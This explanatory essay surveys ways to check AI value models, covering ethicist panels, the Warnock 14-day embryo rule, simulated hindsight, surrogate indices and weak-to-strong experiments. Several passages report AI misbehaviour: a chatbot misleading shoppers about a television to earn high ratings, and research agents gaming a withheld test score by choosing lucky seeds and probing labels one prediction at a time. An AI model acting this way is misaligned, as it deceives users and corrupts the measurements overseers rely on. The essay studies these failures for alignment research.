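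Wording mattered even more. One scenario described a disease that would kill 800 people. A safe programme would save 200, and a risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read the same outcomes described as numbers of deaths. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about people saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

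This may not be a bias. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions would differ in meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing should know that the numbers are meant exactly. They add that if Mandel were right, the wording should have had the same effect on scenarios that came second, but answers to those moved towards the answers people gave to the opposite wording. The finding about principles is less secure. In 2015 the order of the cases made no detectable difference to philosophers' support for double effect, which was 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second.

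Other experiments have produced results slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2022) reports a preregistered study of five framing effects in moral philosophers and laypeople. Its stories had new details but followed familiar patterns. In one, a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no significant effect on philosophers. Across all five stories, though, framing affected both groups, and the effect on philosophers was smaller but not significantly so. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests, but expected it to replicate.

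Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, reviews a study that came closer to giving experts an unfamiliar case. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer took the choice between pushing somebody and doing nothing, and added four intermediate options. Seeing the six-option version first significantly changed how ethicists judged the original pair, but had no significant effect on laypeople. This is only one experiment, but it gives a reason not to assume that practice on a standard case makes people's judgments steadier on a variation of it.

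Some of the evidence against philosophers as expert judges is also weak. Tobia and colleagues reported in 2013 that philosophers' moral verdicts depended on whether a story was about "you" or someone else. Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study found no such effect in philosophers or laypeople.

### How far philosophers agree

Resistance to bias is a modest standard. Horvath contrasts it with mastery, where an expert's verdicts are far better than a beginner's, and uses chess as his example. An average international master loses to an average club player about 0.6% of the time. If philosophers had anything like that advantage, he argues, their verdicts should differ greatly from laypeople's, but in most experiments they don't. The two groups' answers differed significantly in only two of the five moral stories above.

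This argument depends on which cases are chosen. A surgeon and a bus driver will agree that a severed artery is an emergency, but we can't tell from their agreement which of them should operate. Moral mastery might likewise show only on hard cases, and researchers would then need some way of knowing the right answers.

Agreement among philosophers might take the place of an answer key. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions. One question was whether they would enter the experience machine, an imaginary device Robert Nozick described in 1974 that would give its user any pleasant experiences they liked, none of them real. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered would not enter, or leaned that way, and 13% would. Philosophers agreed less about the Push case, in which pushing a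 man off a bridge would save five people on the track below. There, 56% would not push and 22% would.

These cases are among the most familiar in the subject, and philosophers have read the same articles about them, so their agreement may reflect a shared education. Their agreement may also be less firm than it looks. Horvath describes an experiment in which Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the experience machine thought experiment. They were somewhat more consistent than laypeople, but 29% gave inconsistent answers.

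Comparisons between ethicists and language models have so far measured how people rate their advice, not how well ethicists would serve as evaluators. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in *The New York Times*. On average, they found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The letters were new to Appiah when he answered them, but they concerned the kind of everyday troubles that an advice columnist sees constantly.

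The result is evidence of what readers find persuasive. If lay raters could reliably recognise the better moral advice, a developer could ask them instead of the ethicist. If they can't, their preference for the model's answers is weak evidence that those answers are better. In either case, the result doesn't support using the model as a substitute expert on options the raters couldn't judge.

### Running a panel

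A good procedure can remove some errors even if the members have no special moral insight. One common design is a version of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. (It has nothing to do with the Delphi model.)

1. Members write down their verdicts independently, without seeing the model's verdict or one another's.
2. They exchange reasons, preferably without names.
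3. They give a second verdict, and the organisers keep both.
4. The organisers combine the verdicts into a label and report how far members disagreed.

Members who give their verdicts independently can't simply follow the chair or whoever speaks first. The organisers can also vary the order and wording between members. Going by the 2015 experiment, if everyone on a panel rated Switch after Push, the average would be 4.2, and adding members would not reduce the effect of the order. With half the members in each order, the average would be 3.7 and the one-point gap between the halves would reveal the order effect, though 3.7 might still not be the correct rating.

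Exchanging reasons helps when somebody has misread the scenario, missed a fact or made an invalid inference. In the embryo case, the embryologist can correct a lawyer who has the dates wrong. But discussion cannot correct a mistaken assumption that everyone shares. Reasons may also have less influence than philosophers hope. Horvath cites an experiment by Tomasz Wysocki in which arguments for and against a verdict on a standard puzzle about knowledge had no significant effect on participants' answers. The puzzle wasn't about morality, and moral arguments may have more effect.

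A second round lets panel members act on what they have learned, but it also lets them give in to the majority. The panel has probably improved if members converge after reading a new fact, but it may just have lost its initial independence if they converge after learning only how the others voted. Organisers can tell these apart by asking each member which reason changed their judgment, and by running another panel that sees the reasons but not the votes.

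Averaging a panel's scores reduces random errors but not shared bias. If each member's score differs from the correct one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 independent members has a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5 points. But a bias that raises all 16 scores by one point also raises the average by one point. When members' errors are only partly correlated, a standard formula gives the limit on how much averaging can help. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the panel considers embryo research murder and the other half considers it harmless, an average of "moderately bad" represents no member's opinion, so a developer should keep the two verdicts separate.

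### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Laboratories could now hold living human embryos, and British law had no rules on what anyone could do with them. In 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the biologist Anne McLaren, an expert on early development. The committee invited evidence from medical bodies, churches and the public, and reported in 1984.

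The committee recommended allowing licensed research on embryos until 14 days after fertilisation, and making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory any longer. The main biological reason was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body's axis will form. Until roughly then, an embryo can still split into twins, so it isn't settled how many individuals will develop from it.

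McLaren and other scientists could tell the committee when the streak appears, but their science couldn't establish that individuality is what matters. Other bodies had proposed different limits after looking at the same biology. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop, and the Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation. The committee acknowledged that no single stage of development stands out biologically as the point to stop. It wanted a precise limit partly to calm public anxiety, and a number of days is easy to understand and enforce.

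The members also disagreed with one another. Three opposed all research on human embryos. Another four accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but objected to creating embryos for research, which the other nine would allow. A test set that recorded only "permissible until day 14" would have left out most of this disagreement.

Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. For about 30 years nobody could reach it, because embryos in laboratories didn't survive that long. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and ended their experiments because of the rule. Pressure to change the rule grew. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its ban on growing embryos past 14 days in 2021 and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days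 in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator proposed the same in 2024.

Supporters of the longer limit point out that organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, when scientists can hardly observe human development, and that tissue from terminated pregnancies is available for later stages. Opponents answer that a limit does little to restrain scientists if it is extended as soon as it gets in their way.

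The committee's rule has a track record as a way to regulate research. It was clear, and scientists worked under it for decades. But it has hardly any record as a moral verdict that day 14 is acceptable and day 20 is not. Nobody has grown embryos to day 20 and found out that doing so was wrong or harmless, and it is hard to say how anyone could find that out. Experiments would show what such an embryo is like, but people would still have to decide whether that matters.

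Supporters of research also gave up nothing in 1984 by accepting a limit they couldn't reach, so their agreement was poor evidence of what they would think once it restricted research. The main changes by 2016 were in the technology and the expected benefits, while the biological fact about the primitive streak stayed the same. A value model that preferred 28 days would have failed a test based on the 1984 report and might pass one based on the 2024 proposal, even though neither panel had found a mistake in the other's facts.

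The committee also hit the conceivability ceiling. Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos. No egg is fertilised, so there is no day from which to count to 14, and the committee's rule doesn't cover these structures. The members can't be blamed for leaving them out, but extending the rule means deciding again what the limit was for.

### Expertise without feedback

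People become experts by practising on many cases and learning quickly how they did. Horvath points out that a chess player studies thousands of positions and can check each judgment against a stronger player or a computer. Philosophers get nothing comparable. A student who gives an unusual verdict on the trolley problem may hear objections, but no later event shows that the verdict was wrong. Standard training also doesn't reveal whether the order of the cases influenced the student's verdict.

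Skill in reasoning might still transfer to new cases, as Singer's argument suggests, and there is some evidence that philosophers have this skill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which philosophers did better than others on short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. But they also cite an experiment in which a 40-hour course in formal logic didn't improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known logical puzzle. And whatever reasoning skill philosophers have didn't stop order and wording from affecting their judgments about moral cases they knew well.

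Researchers could get better evidence by giving philosophers and equally well-informed laypeople the same scenarios, all new to both groups, in varied orders and wordings. They could then compare how steady each group's verdicts are and how often each notices relevant facts that the descriptions leave implicit. If philosophers did better, they would be more useful judges of options that can be described to them, though even steady verdicts can be wrong.

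For ordinary options, a panel is most useful for its factual knowledge, since there is little sign that its moral verdicts are better than anyone else's. For describable options, facts and arguments matter more because people have no settled opinion. A panel's considered verdict on these is probably a better label than a quick survey answer, though nobody has checked its accuracy. Experts can't judge options beyond human understanding either.

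In the contentment example, philosophers' refusal to enter the experience machine suggests that a panel would rank the new option below the status quo, which would count against Model A. But that ranking fits both Model B and Model C, and no panel member has ever been able to learn whether such a verdict about a whole society was right.

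## Waiting for outcomes and judging them afterwards

Expert panels usually give their verdicts before anybody has tried the option, so they have to guess how it would turn out as well as decide whether that would be good. Delayed evaluation removes the guessing. It has four steps:

1. Researchers record the value model's verdict, the question they will ask people later and the date on which they will ask it.
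2. Somebody carries out the option or pilots it on a small scale, preferably alongside a comparison group that carries on as before.
3. On the agreed date, people who have lived with the results or seen them give their own verdicts without knowing the model's.
4. The researchers compare the two.

The order matters because anyone who chooses the question after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes.

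This check can work for options that people would struggle to judge from a description. In 1990 few people could have said much about social media from a description, but most of its users have an opinion of it now. The drawback is that researchers have to wait, so they have developed two substitutes, simulated outcomes and short-term proxies.

### Simulated hindsight

Chatbot users often rate a conversation as soon as it ends, before they have acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. For example, if a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper gives a high rating and discovers the error only at home.

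They propose showing the rater a simulated outcome before the rater chooses between two conversations. A language model simulates what the customer would buy and whether the product would do what the customer needs. The researchers trained some chatbots on choices made after seeing the simulated outcome and others on choices made before the outcome. In both cases, a larger language model played the customers and raters.

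Then 200 people used the chatbots in a mock shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy one. Participants rated the service, then buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The study also scored each decision's "true utility" as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a product that met it, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

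| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received equally good ratings before the outcome, but customers of the first one did worse on average than they would have if they had bought nothing.

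The mock shop is an easy case for hindsight because shoppers lacked one fact and everybody agreed on what made a purchase good. Learning the outcome corrected a false belief about a television, and nobody had to decide whether 8K resolution is worth wanting.

The simulation may also be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that hindsight reduces the problem even if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer changes how that model predicts the product will perform. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by misleading people, but the prediction can still be wrong. A language model's training data includes a lot about televisions but no records of a society in which everyone is content and nobody directs their own life, so raters would be judging a story the model made up.

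### Short-term proxies

The other substitute for waiting is to predict the long-term outcome from early results. In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a method for this called the surrogate index.

Suppose a city starts a school programme for ten-year-olds and wants to know how it will affect their earnings at 30. Older records show that each extra point on a test at age 12 goes with £200 more in yearly earnings at 30. If the programme raises scores by five points, the index predicts a gain of £1,000 a year. In general, with Y for the long-term outcome, S for the short-term results and X for what researchers know about people beforehand,

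index(S, X) = expected Y given S and X

estimated effect = average index with the option − average index without it

The key assumption is that the option affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states this formally as the condition that, once we know S and X, knowing who took part doesn't help us predict Y. The assumption fails if the programme also makes children more persistent in a way that raises their earnings but not their test scores, or if teachers raise the scores by drilling children for the test. The method also needs a fair comparison between participants and others, and the relation between scores and earnings must be the same as in the older records.

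Even if the programme affects earnings only through scores, the index can be wrong. Children of wealthy parents may get higher scores and later earn more through family connections. If the records leave out family wealth, the index counts those earnings as an effect of the scores and predicts too large a gain. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this kind of error and its extreme form, the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the short-term result but worsens the long-term one.

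Companies can test the surrogate index by waiting to see whether its predictions were right. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with the effects at day 63 in 200 Netflix experiments. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. In one analysis, the index identified 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, and in another it identified 65%. These lower figures are more informative than the 95% if most changes had no detectable effect, because a method that never detected an effect would then also agree with the later results most of the time.

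*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a longer test in which, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy based on short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing one.

In both tests, the company already knew which long-term number it cared about, but a surrogate index for whether an option is good needs a long-term measure of goodness, which somebody has to choose. In the contentment example, c = s in all past records, so reported contentment would predict any later measure of a good life as well as self-direction would. An option that raises c and lowers s breaks the key assumption, and we couldn't tell from the records. Adding s to the index wouldn't help, because we couldn't work out its weight from the records either.

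### Test-tube babies before and after 1978

In vitro fertilisation is a popular example of people changing their minds after seeing how something turns out. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* describes a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans believed producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Soon after Louise Brown's birth in July 1978, 60% told Gallup they approved.

The two polls asked different questions, though, so they can't show how far opinion moved. An appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), written for the American government, reprints Gallup's wording. Interviewers explained the procedure, gave one reason for it and one against, and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. 60% were in favour and 27% opposed, and 53% said they would use the treatment if they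 needed it. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, points to the public's early approval as evidence that there was no turnaround. It objects to commentators who cite a turnaround as a reason to expect people to get used to cloning.

Gallup began interviewing ten days after the birth, so people were reacting to a single healthy baby. One healthy birth was still informative, because health experts had disagreed about whether the procedure could produce a normal child (Kiefer, 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). In a Harris poll of American women taken at the same time, 85% thought the procedure should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, but 63% would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects.

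Better evidence of a change comes from Australia, where 14 surveys between 1981 and 2001 asked about IVF for infertile married couples. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports that approval fell by eight points in the first year but rose overall from 77% to 86%. By 2001, nearly 2% of Australian babies were conceived through IVF, so many respondents probably knew a family that had used it.

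Experience may not explain the whole increase. Each survey sampled different people, and younger people replaced older ones over the 20 years. In Gallup's 1978 poll, 71% of Americans under 30 were in favour, compared with 47% of those aged 50 and over. Press coverage may have mattered too. *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'* describes how British newspapers in 1978 mostly celebrated one couple's happiness rather than treating the birth as a science story.

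People did not come to accept every use of IVF, either. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* reports that the share of Australians who strongly disapproved of using it to choose a child's sex rose from 31% in 2007 to 40% in 2016.

The birth of a healthy baby also couldn't settle one of the main objections to IVF, which was about the loss of embryos. The ethicists André Hellegers and Richard McCormick estimated that about 200 embryos had died after transfer in the research that led to Louise Brown's birth. If an embryo has the moral standing of a child, those deaths count heavily against the procedure, however healthy she was. In the Harris poll, 45% of women would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard the spare embryos, and 40% would not. Her birth was evidence about safety, but people still had to decide what moral standing an embryo has,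 as the Warnock Committee later had to.

### Bad outcomes from good decisions

*A Baby Named Louise* quotes Louise Brown's remark that it is hard to know what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. Some babies have disabilities however their parents conceive them. If she had been one of them, people might have turned against IVF even though it had not caused her disability.

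Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that a harmful outcome can't by itself show that an AI system was misaligned, meaning that it failed to do what people intend. A well-aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000, 17 years before researchers at Google published it. By the standards of 2000, the invention might reasonably have seemed just what people wanted. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, a test based on eventual results would classify the system as misaligned.

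He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what somebody could have known at the time. He also warns that if nobody writes down the intention in advance, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended, so no evidence could count against the charge of misalignment.

The argument applies to value models that score risky options. Suppose an option has a 90% chance of a result worth 10 points and a 10% chance of one worth −20. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, so a score of 7 is correct even if the bad result happens.

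Researchers could reduce the role of luck in two ways. The first is to compare the model's odds with the results of many options. If a model scores 200 independent options with these odds, about 20 should turn out badly, and 60 bad results would be strong evidence that the odds were wrong. But this requires many similar options, and an unprecedented one may be tried only once. The second is to describe the actual result to the model and ask for a new score. People and the model would then be judging the same known result, so a difference between them would reflect their values rather than their forecasts. This works even with a single option, if the description includes everything that matters.

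### Options that nobody chose

Researchers can observe outcomes only for options that somebody carried out, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant it releases before trial commits a crime, but not whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed one if released.

When people use a value model to choose what to try, they see outcomes only for the options it scores highly. They will notice when it scores a bad option too high, but not when it scores a good one too low. Suppose a model approves 300 of 1,000 proposals, and 270 of those turn out well. The model looks 90% accurate, but its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, because nobody knows how the 700 rejected proposals would have turned out.

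Selection can also make an error worse over time. Großmann cites work on predictive policing in which software sends more officers to an area, the officers observe more crime there, and the software uses their reports to send even more officers there.

The most reliable remedy is to carry out a random sample of the rejected options. If the developer in this example tried 70 of the 700 rejected proposals and 14 turned out well, the estimated error rate among rejections would be 20%, with a margin of about 9 percentage points. When random trials aren't possible, researchers can use differences in how strict decision-makers are. If lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants, the lenient judges' records show what happens to some people whom strict judges would have jailed.

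This helps with loans, bail and minor business decisions, but not with an option that every decision-maker refuses. Nobody should carry out a plan at random if the model's low score might mean the plan would kill people.

### Options that nobody can undo

Waiting for outcomes identifies a bad option only after it has done its damage. That is acceptable when the option is buying a disappointing television, but not when it is a plan that could cause a country's institutions to collapse. In the worst cases, the option also removes the people who would have judged it.

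A pilot limits the damage, and developers can expand it in stages and write a rule in advance for when to stop. The women in the Harris poll who wanted more testing were asking for much the same thing. But small pilots often miss rare harms. If an option kills one person in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in a pilot of 1,000 people will die from it. In a country of 50 million people, it would kill about 5,000.

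Pilots can also miss harms that appear only at full scale. A town that tries a new way of organising society still trades with its neighbours, and its unhappy residents can move away. Those protections disappear if the whole country adopts the plan, so the pilot may have tested a safer option than the full plan. Making the pilot more like the full version makes it more informative but also harder to reverse.

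### Choosing when to judge

Evaluators also have to decide how long to wait. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a short-run effect as the effect after seven days or the length of a typical experiment, and a long-run effect as the effect after a longer period that depends on the context. That flexibility is reasonable for a company testing a website, but two evaluators of a social change could choose different periods and reach opposite conclusions from the same history.

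Liang and colleagues' formula for a person's utility makes the choice explicit by multiplying the reward in each period t by γ to the power t, then adding up the results. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an option is worth 1 point a year for 20 years and −1 point a year forever after. With γ = 0.95, its total value is about 5.7 points. With γ = 0.98, it is about −16.8. No later event can show which γ is right, because γ is a judgment about how much the future matters.

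Researchers can choose in advance several dates for judging an outcome and report the results for all of them. If people approve of an option after one year, ten years and thirty years, the choice of date matters less. If their verdict changes, reporting only one date would hide the change. But even agreement over thirty years can't rule out a later reversal, and a developer who needs a verdict this year can't wait that long.

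### Options that change their judges

People's values may have changed by the time they judge an outcome. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, everyone who has become one recommends it, but they are judging by the preferences they now have as vampires.

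IVF has a milder version of this problem. A mother who loves her child can hardly wish the treatment had never happened, whatever she would have thought of it beforehand. Her approval is sincere, but the child's birth made it likely.

An AI system might produce such changes deliberately or as a side effect. Großmann suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own, and so change the standard by which they judge those systems. He draws on *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. Every definition either tended to permit undesirable influence on those preferences or made the system too cautious.

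A follow-up study can compare verdicts from participants before they start and again afterwards, from a comparison group that never tried the option, and from people who tried it and left. If they all agree, it hardly matters that the experience changed some of the judges. If they disagree, researchers can look at what caused the change. Participants may have changed their minds for a good reason, such as learning about side effects, or a bad one, such as taking a drug that makes people approve of everything. Many causes fall between these, and sorting them requires moral judgment.

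In the contentment example, suppose a town adopts the new option for five years and its residents then report the contentment of 10 that the example stipulates. If the researchers treat these reports as the correct verdict, Model A's score of 10 is right, Model C's 5 is too low, and Model B's 0 is as wrong as possible.

But residents would report 10 whether Model A or Model B was correct, so someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should still think so afterwards.

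Asking whether residents want to keep the arrangement is a little better, but people who are fully satisfied will probably say yes, and they have not made a decision of their own for five years. A stronger test would return some of them to the old way of life for a year and then ask which they preferred. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar standard in the nineteenth century, arguing that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. If most of the returned residents wanted to go back to the arrangement, that would be some evidence for Model A, since they would have control over their own lives when they chose. The evidence would be weaker if five years without making decisions had left them afraid to make any, which the researchers could check by comparing them with people who had never lived in the town. That comparison would be impossible if the whole society had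 adopted the option.

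## Experiments that withhold known judgments

Outcomes take time to arrive, but researchers can test a value model sooner by withholding judgments that people have already made. They choose two groups of options that people can judge, such as easy and hard maths problems or ordinary and unusual requests. They train the model only on judgments of the first group, then score it on the second using the judgments they withheld.

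This design withholds a whole kind of judgment from training, rather than a random sample. It tests a method of training value models, whereas newly written scenarios test a finished model. A developer wouldn't deploy the model from the experiment, because they would want to train the real one on every judgment available. If the method produces models that judge correctly on many withheld kinds of judgment, that is some evidence that it will also work where nobody can check the answers.

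### Generalization Analogies

Clymer, Baker and colleagues applied this design to reward models in their 2023 paper *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. Each shift paired one dataset for training with a different one for testing. Every item had an instruction and two responses, and the reward model had to pick the response that followed the instruction, so guessing would score 50%.

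| Category | Example of a near side | Example of a far side |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Quality | Choosing between two poor answers | Choosing between two better answers |
| Difficulty | Easy maths | Hard maths |
| Similarity to internet text | Ordinary Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | Instructions in English | Instructions in Spanish |
| Context | History questions | History in a textbook |
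| Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | The better response is shorter | The better response is longer |

Most of these are simply large changes. The shifts about personas and spurious cues look for particular mistakes.

LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, did well on the large changes. After training on Python tasks, it picked the right response to 84% of the questions about US history. But the same training produced only 42% accuracy when the instructions asked for a wrong answer to a science question, because the model tended to choose the accurate one. The history result therefore doesn't show that the model had learned what following an instruction means and could apply that to any subject. In a simplified version of another test, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use capitals, even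 though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often got such items wrong.

Clymer and colleagues compared LLaMA-30B's verdicts with a rule that picks whichever response is more predictable as text, according to the model before this training. The verdicts matched the rule on 70% of the test items and were correct on 66%, so they indicated which response resembled internet text slightly better than they indicated which one followed the instruction.

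It is less clear why. The researchers suggest that features common in internet text are easier for training to pick up, but they call their evidence for this weak. Another possible explanation is that the models picked up predictability as a shortcut, since the better response was usually also the more predictable one on the near side. In that case they should have copied the rule's mistakes most often when the rule had worked best in training, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2.

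Larger models were more accurate on the large changes but not, on average, on the shifts designed to reveal particular mistakes. Better training methods helped somewhat. The researchers chose 15 of the hardest shifts as a benchmark and compared several methods on it. The best method, which uses patterns in the network's internal activity, was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model) beat it by 94% to 86% on test items that resembled the training data, but did worse on the benchmark shifts. A developer who chose between the two by their accuracy on familiar items would therefore have picked the one that did worse on unfamiliar items.

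LLaMA-30B is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The contrast between 84% and 42% is still a good reason not to trust a method just because it has generalized across one gap that looks wide.

### The elicitation score

A reward model can fail on the far side because it lacks the ability to judge those items, or because it has the ability and the training didn't bring it out. Clymer and colleagues separate these with an elicitation score:

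elicitation = S / T

S is the model's accuracy on the far side after training only on near-side data. T is the accuracy the same model can reach when researchers also train it on far-side data, using the best method they have. The score estimates the share of items within the model's ability that it gets right.

For the shift from Python to US history, S was 84% and the elicitation score was 87%, so T was about 97%. The model could learn to answer nearly all the history questions, and training on Python alone brought out 87% of that ability. When the instructions asked for wrong answers, S was 42.4% and T was 95.2%, so the elicitation score was 42.4 / 95.2 = 45%. The model could judge these items, so its low accuracy came from how the training generalised.

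The elicitation score of 45% is worse than guessing, which would have scored 50 / 95.2 = 53%. Subtracting chance from both the numerator and the denominator makes the result easier to read. The history shift then scores (84 − 50) / (97 − 50) = 72%, and the shift to wrong answers scores (42.4 − 50) / (95.2 − 50) = −17%.

T is also only an estimate of ability, because training on far-side data may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. The researchers found signs of this on some logic puzzles. More importantly, measuring T requires correct far-side labels, so nobody can calculate an elicitation score for the gap that matters most, where no such labels exist.

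### Non-experts supervising, experts checking

Clymer and colleagues mostly trained on labels that were clearly right, but the people supervising an AI system may make mistakes even on the options they judge. To address this problem, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment in 2021 called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who couldn't do the task alone, try to get good work out of the model. The experts, who take no part in that work, then check the results.

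*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned the proposal into a research programme. The experts compare the non-experts' model with one they have carefully supervised themselves, and the difference measures how far the non-experts' method fell short of expert supervision. In the first experiments, participants could only chat with the model and couldn't retrain it, and the paper presents the result as a simple proof of concept. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. Its non-experts know roughly what they want from a program but can't fully specify it or check the result. The aim is for the model's requirements document to be nearly as good as one produced under expert supervision.

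Sandwiching is the only design here that tests real human supervisors, including their tendency to accept confident wrong answers. It requires experts whose verdicts deserve to be the standard. Software engineers can qualify because they can run a program to see whether it works. For moral verdicts, a panel of ethicists would qualify only if someone first showed that it is right more often than the non-experts.

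### Weak models supervising strong ones

Experiments with people are slow, and nobody can recruit a supervisor from a species less intelligent than ours. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with models. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a much larger model on the small model's labels.
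3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the large student 70% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 10 / 20 = 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0%.

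Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the gap between supervisor and student was widest, an extra training term that rewarded confident disagreement with the supervisor raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students did worst on the task most relevant to value models, predicting which chatbot response people preferred. There they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, recovering 10% would put the student at 62%. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference between tasks as an open question.

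One danger is that a student learns its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was widest, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the wrong labels too. Larger students copied fewer of these errors, but the researchers warn against relying on this. The students had no special training in imitating small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say and could therefore copy human mistakes much more easily. The students had also seen human-level text on many of these tasks during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, so their knowledge of the tasks may have been unusually easy to bring out.

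In the recent paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods for the same dataset and reached 0.23. This is a large improvement on the kind of task where the 2023 methods did worst, though the student model had only four billion parameters.

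The experiment is less convincing as evidence about new gaps. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so the withheld labels influenced which methods they chose. Some agents picked lucky random seeds, and some changed one prediction at a time to work out the correct label from the score. On other datasets, the best method worked for both maths and coding, but another worked only for maths. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

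The maths and coding datasets show that a method can score well on the far-side test data without judging well, and that the score alone isn't enough to tell. Agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, and that they could group programs by the language model that wrote them and learn which groups were more often wrong. These shortcuts use none of the strong model's knowledge of maths or programming, but they still worked on the far-side data because the same patterns held there.

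### Easy cases and hard ones

Another version of the design uses correct labels, but only for easy cases. If people can reliably judge simple plans but not complicated ones, a developer would like to train a model on the simple plans and have it judge the complicated ones correctly.

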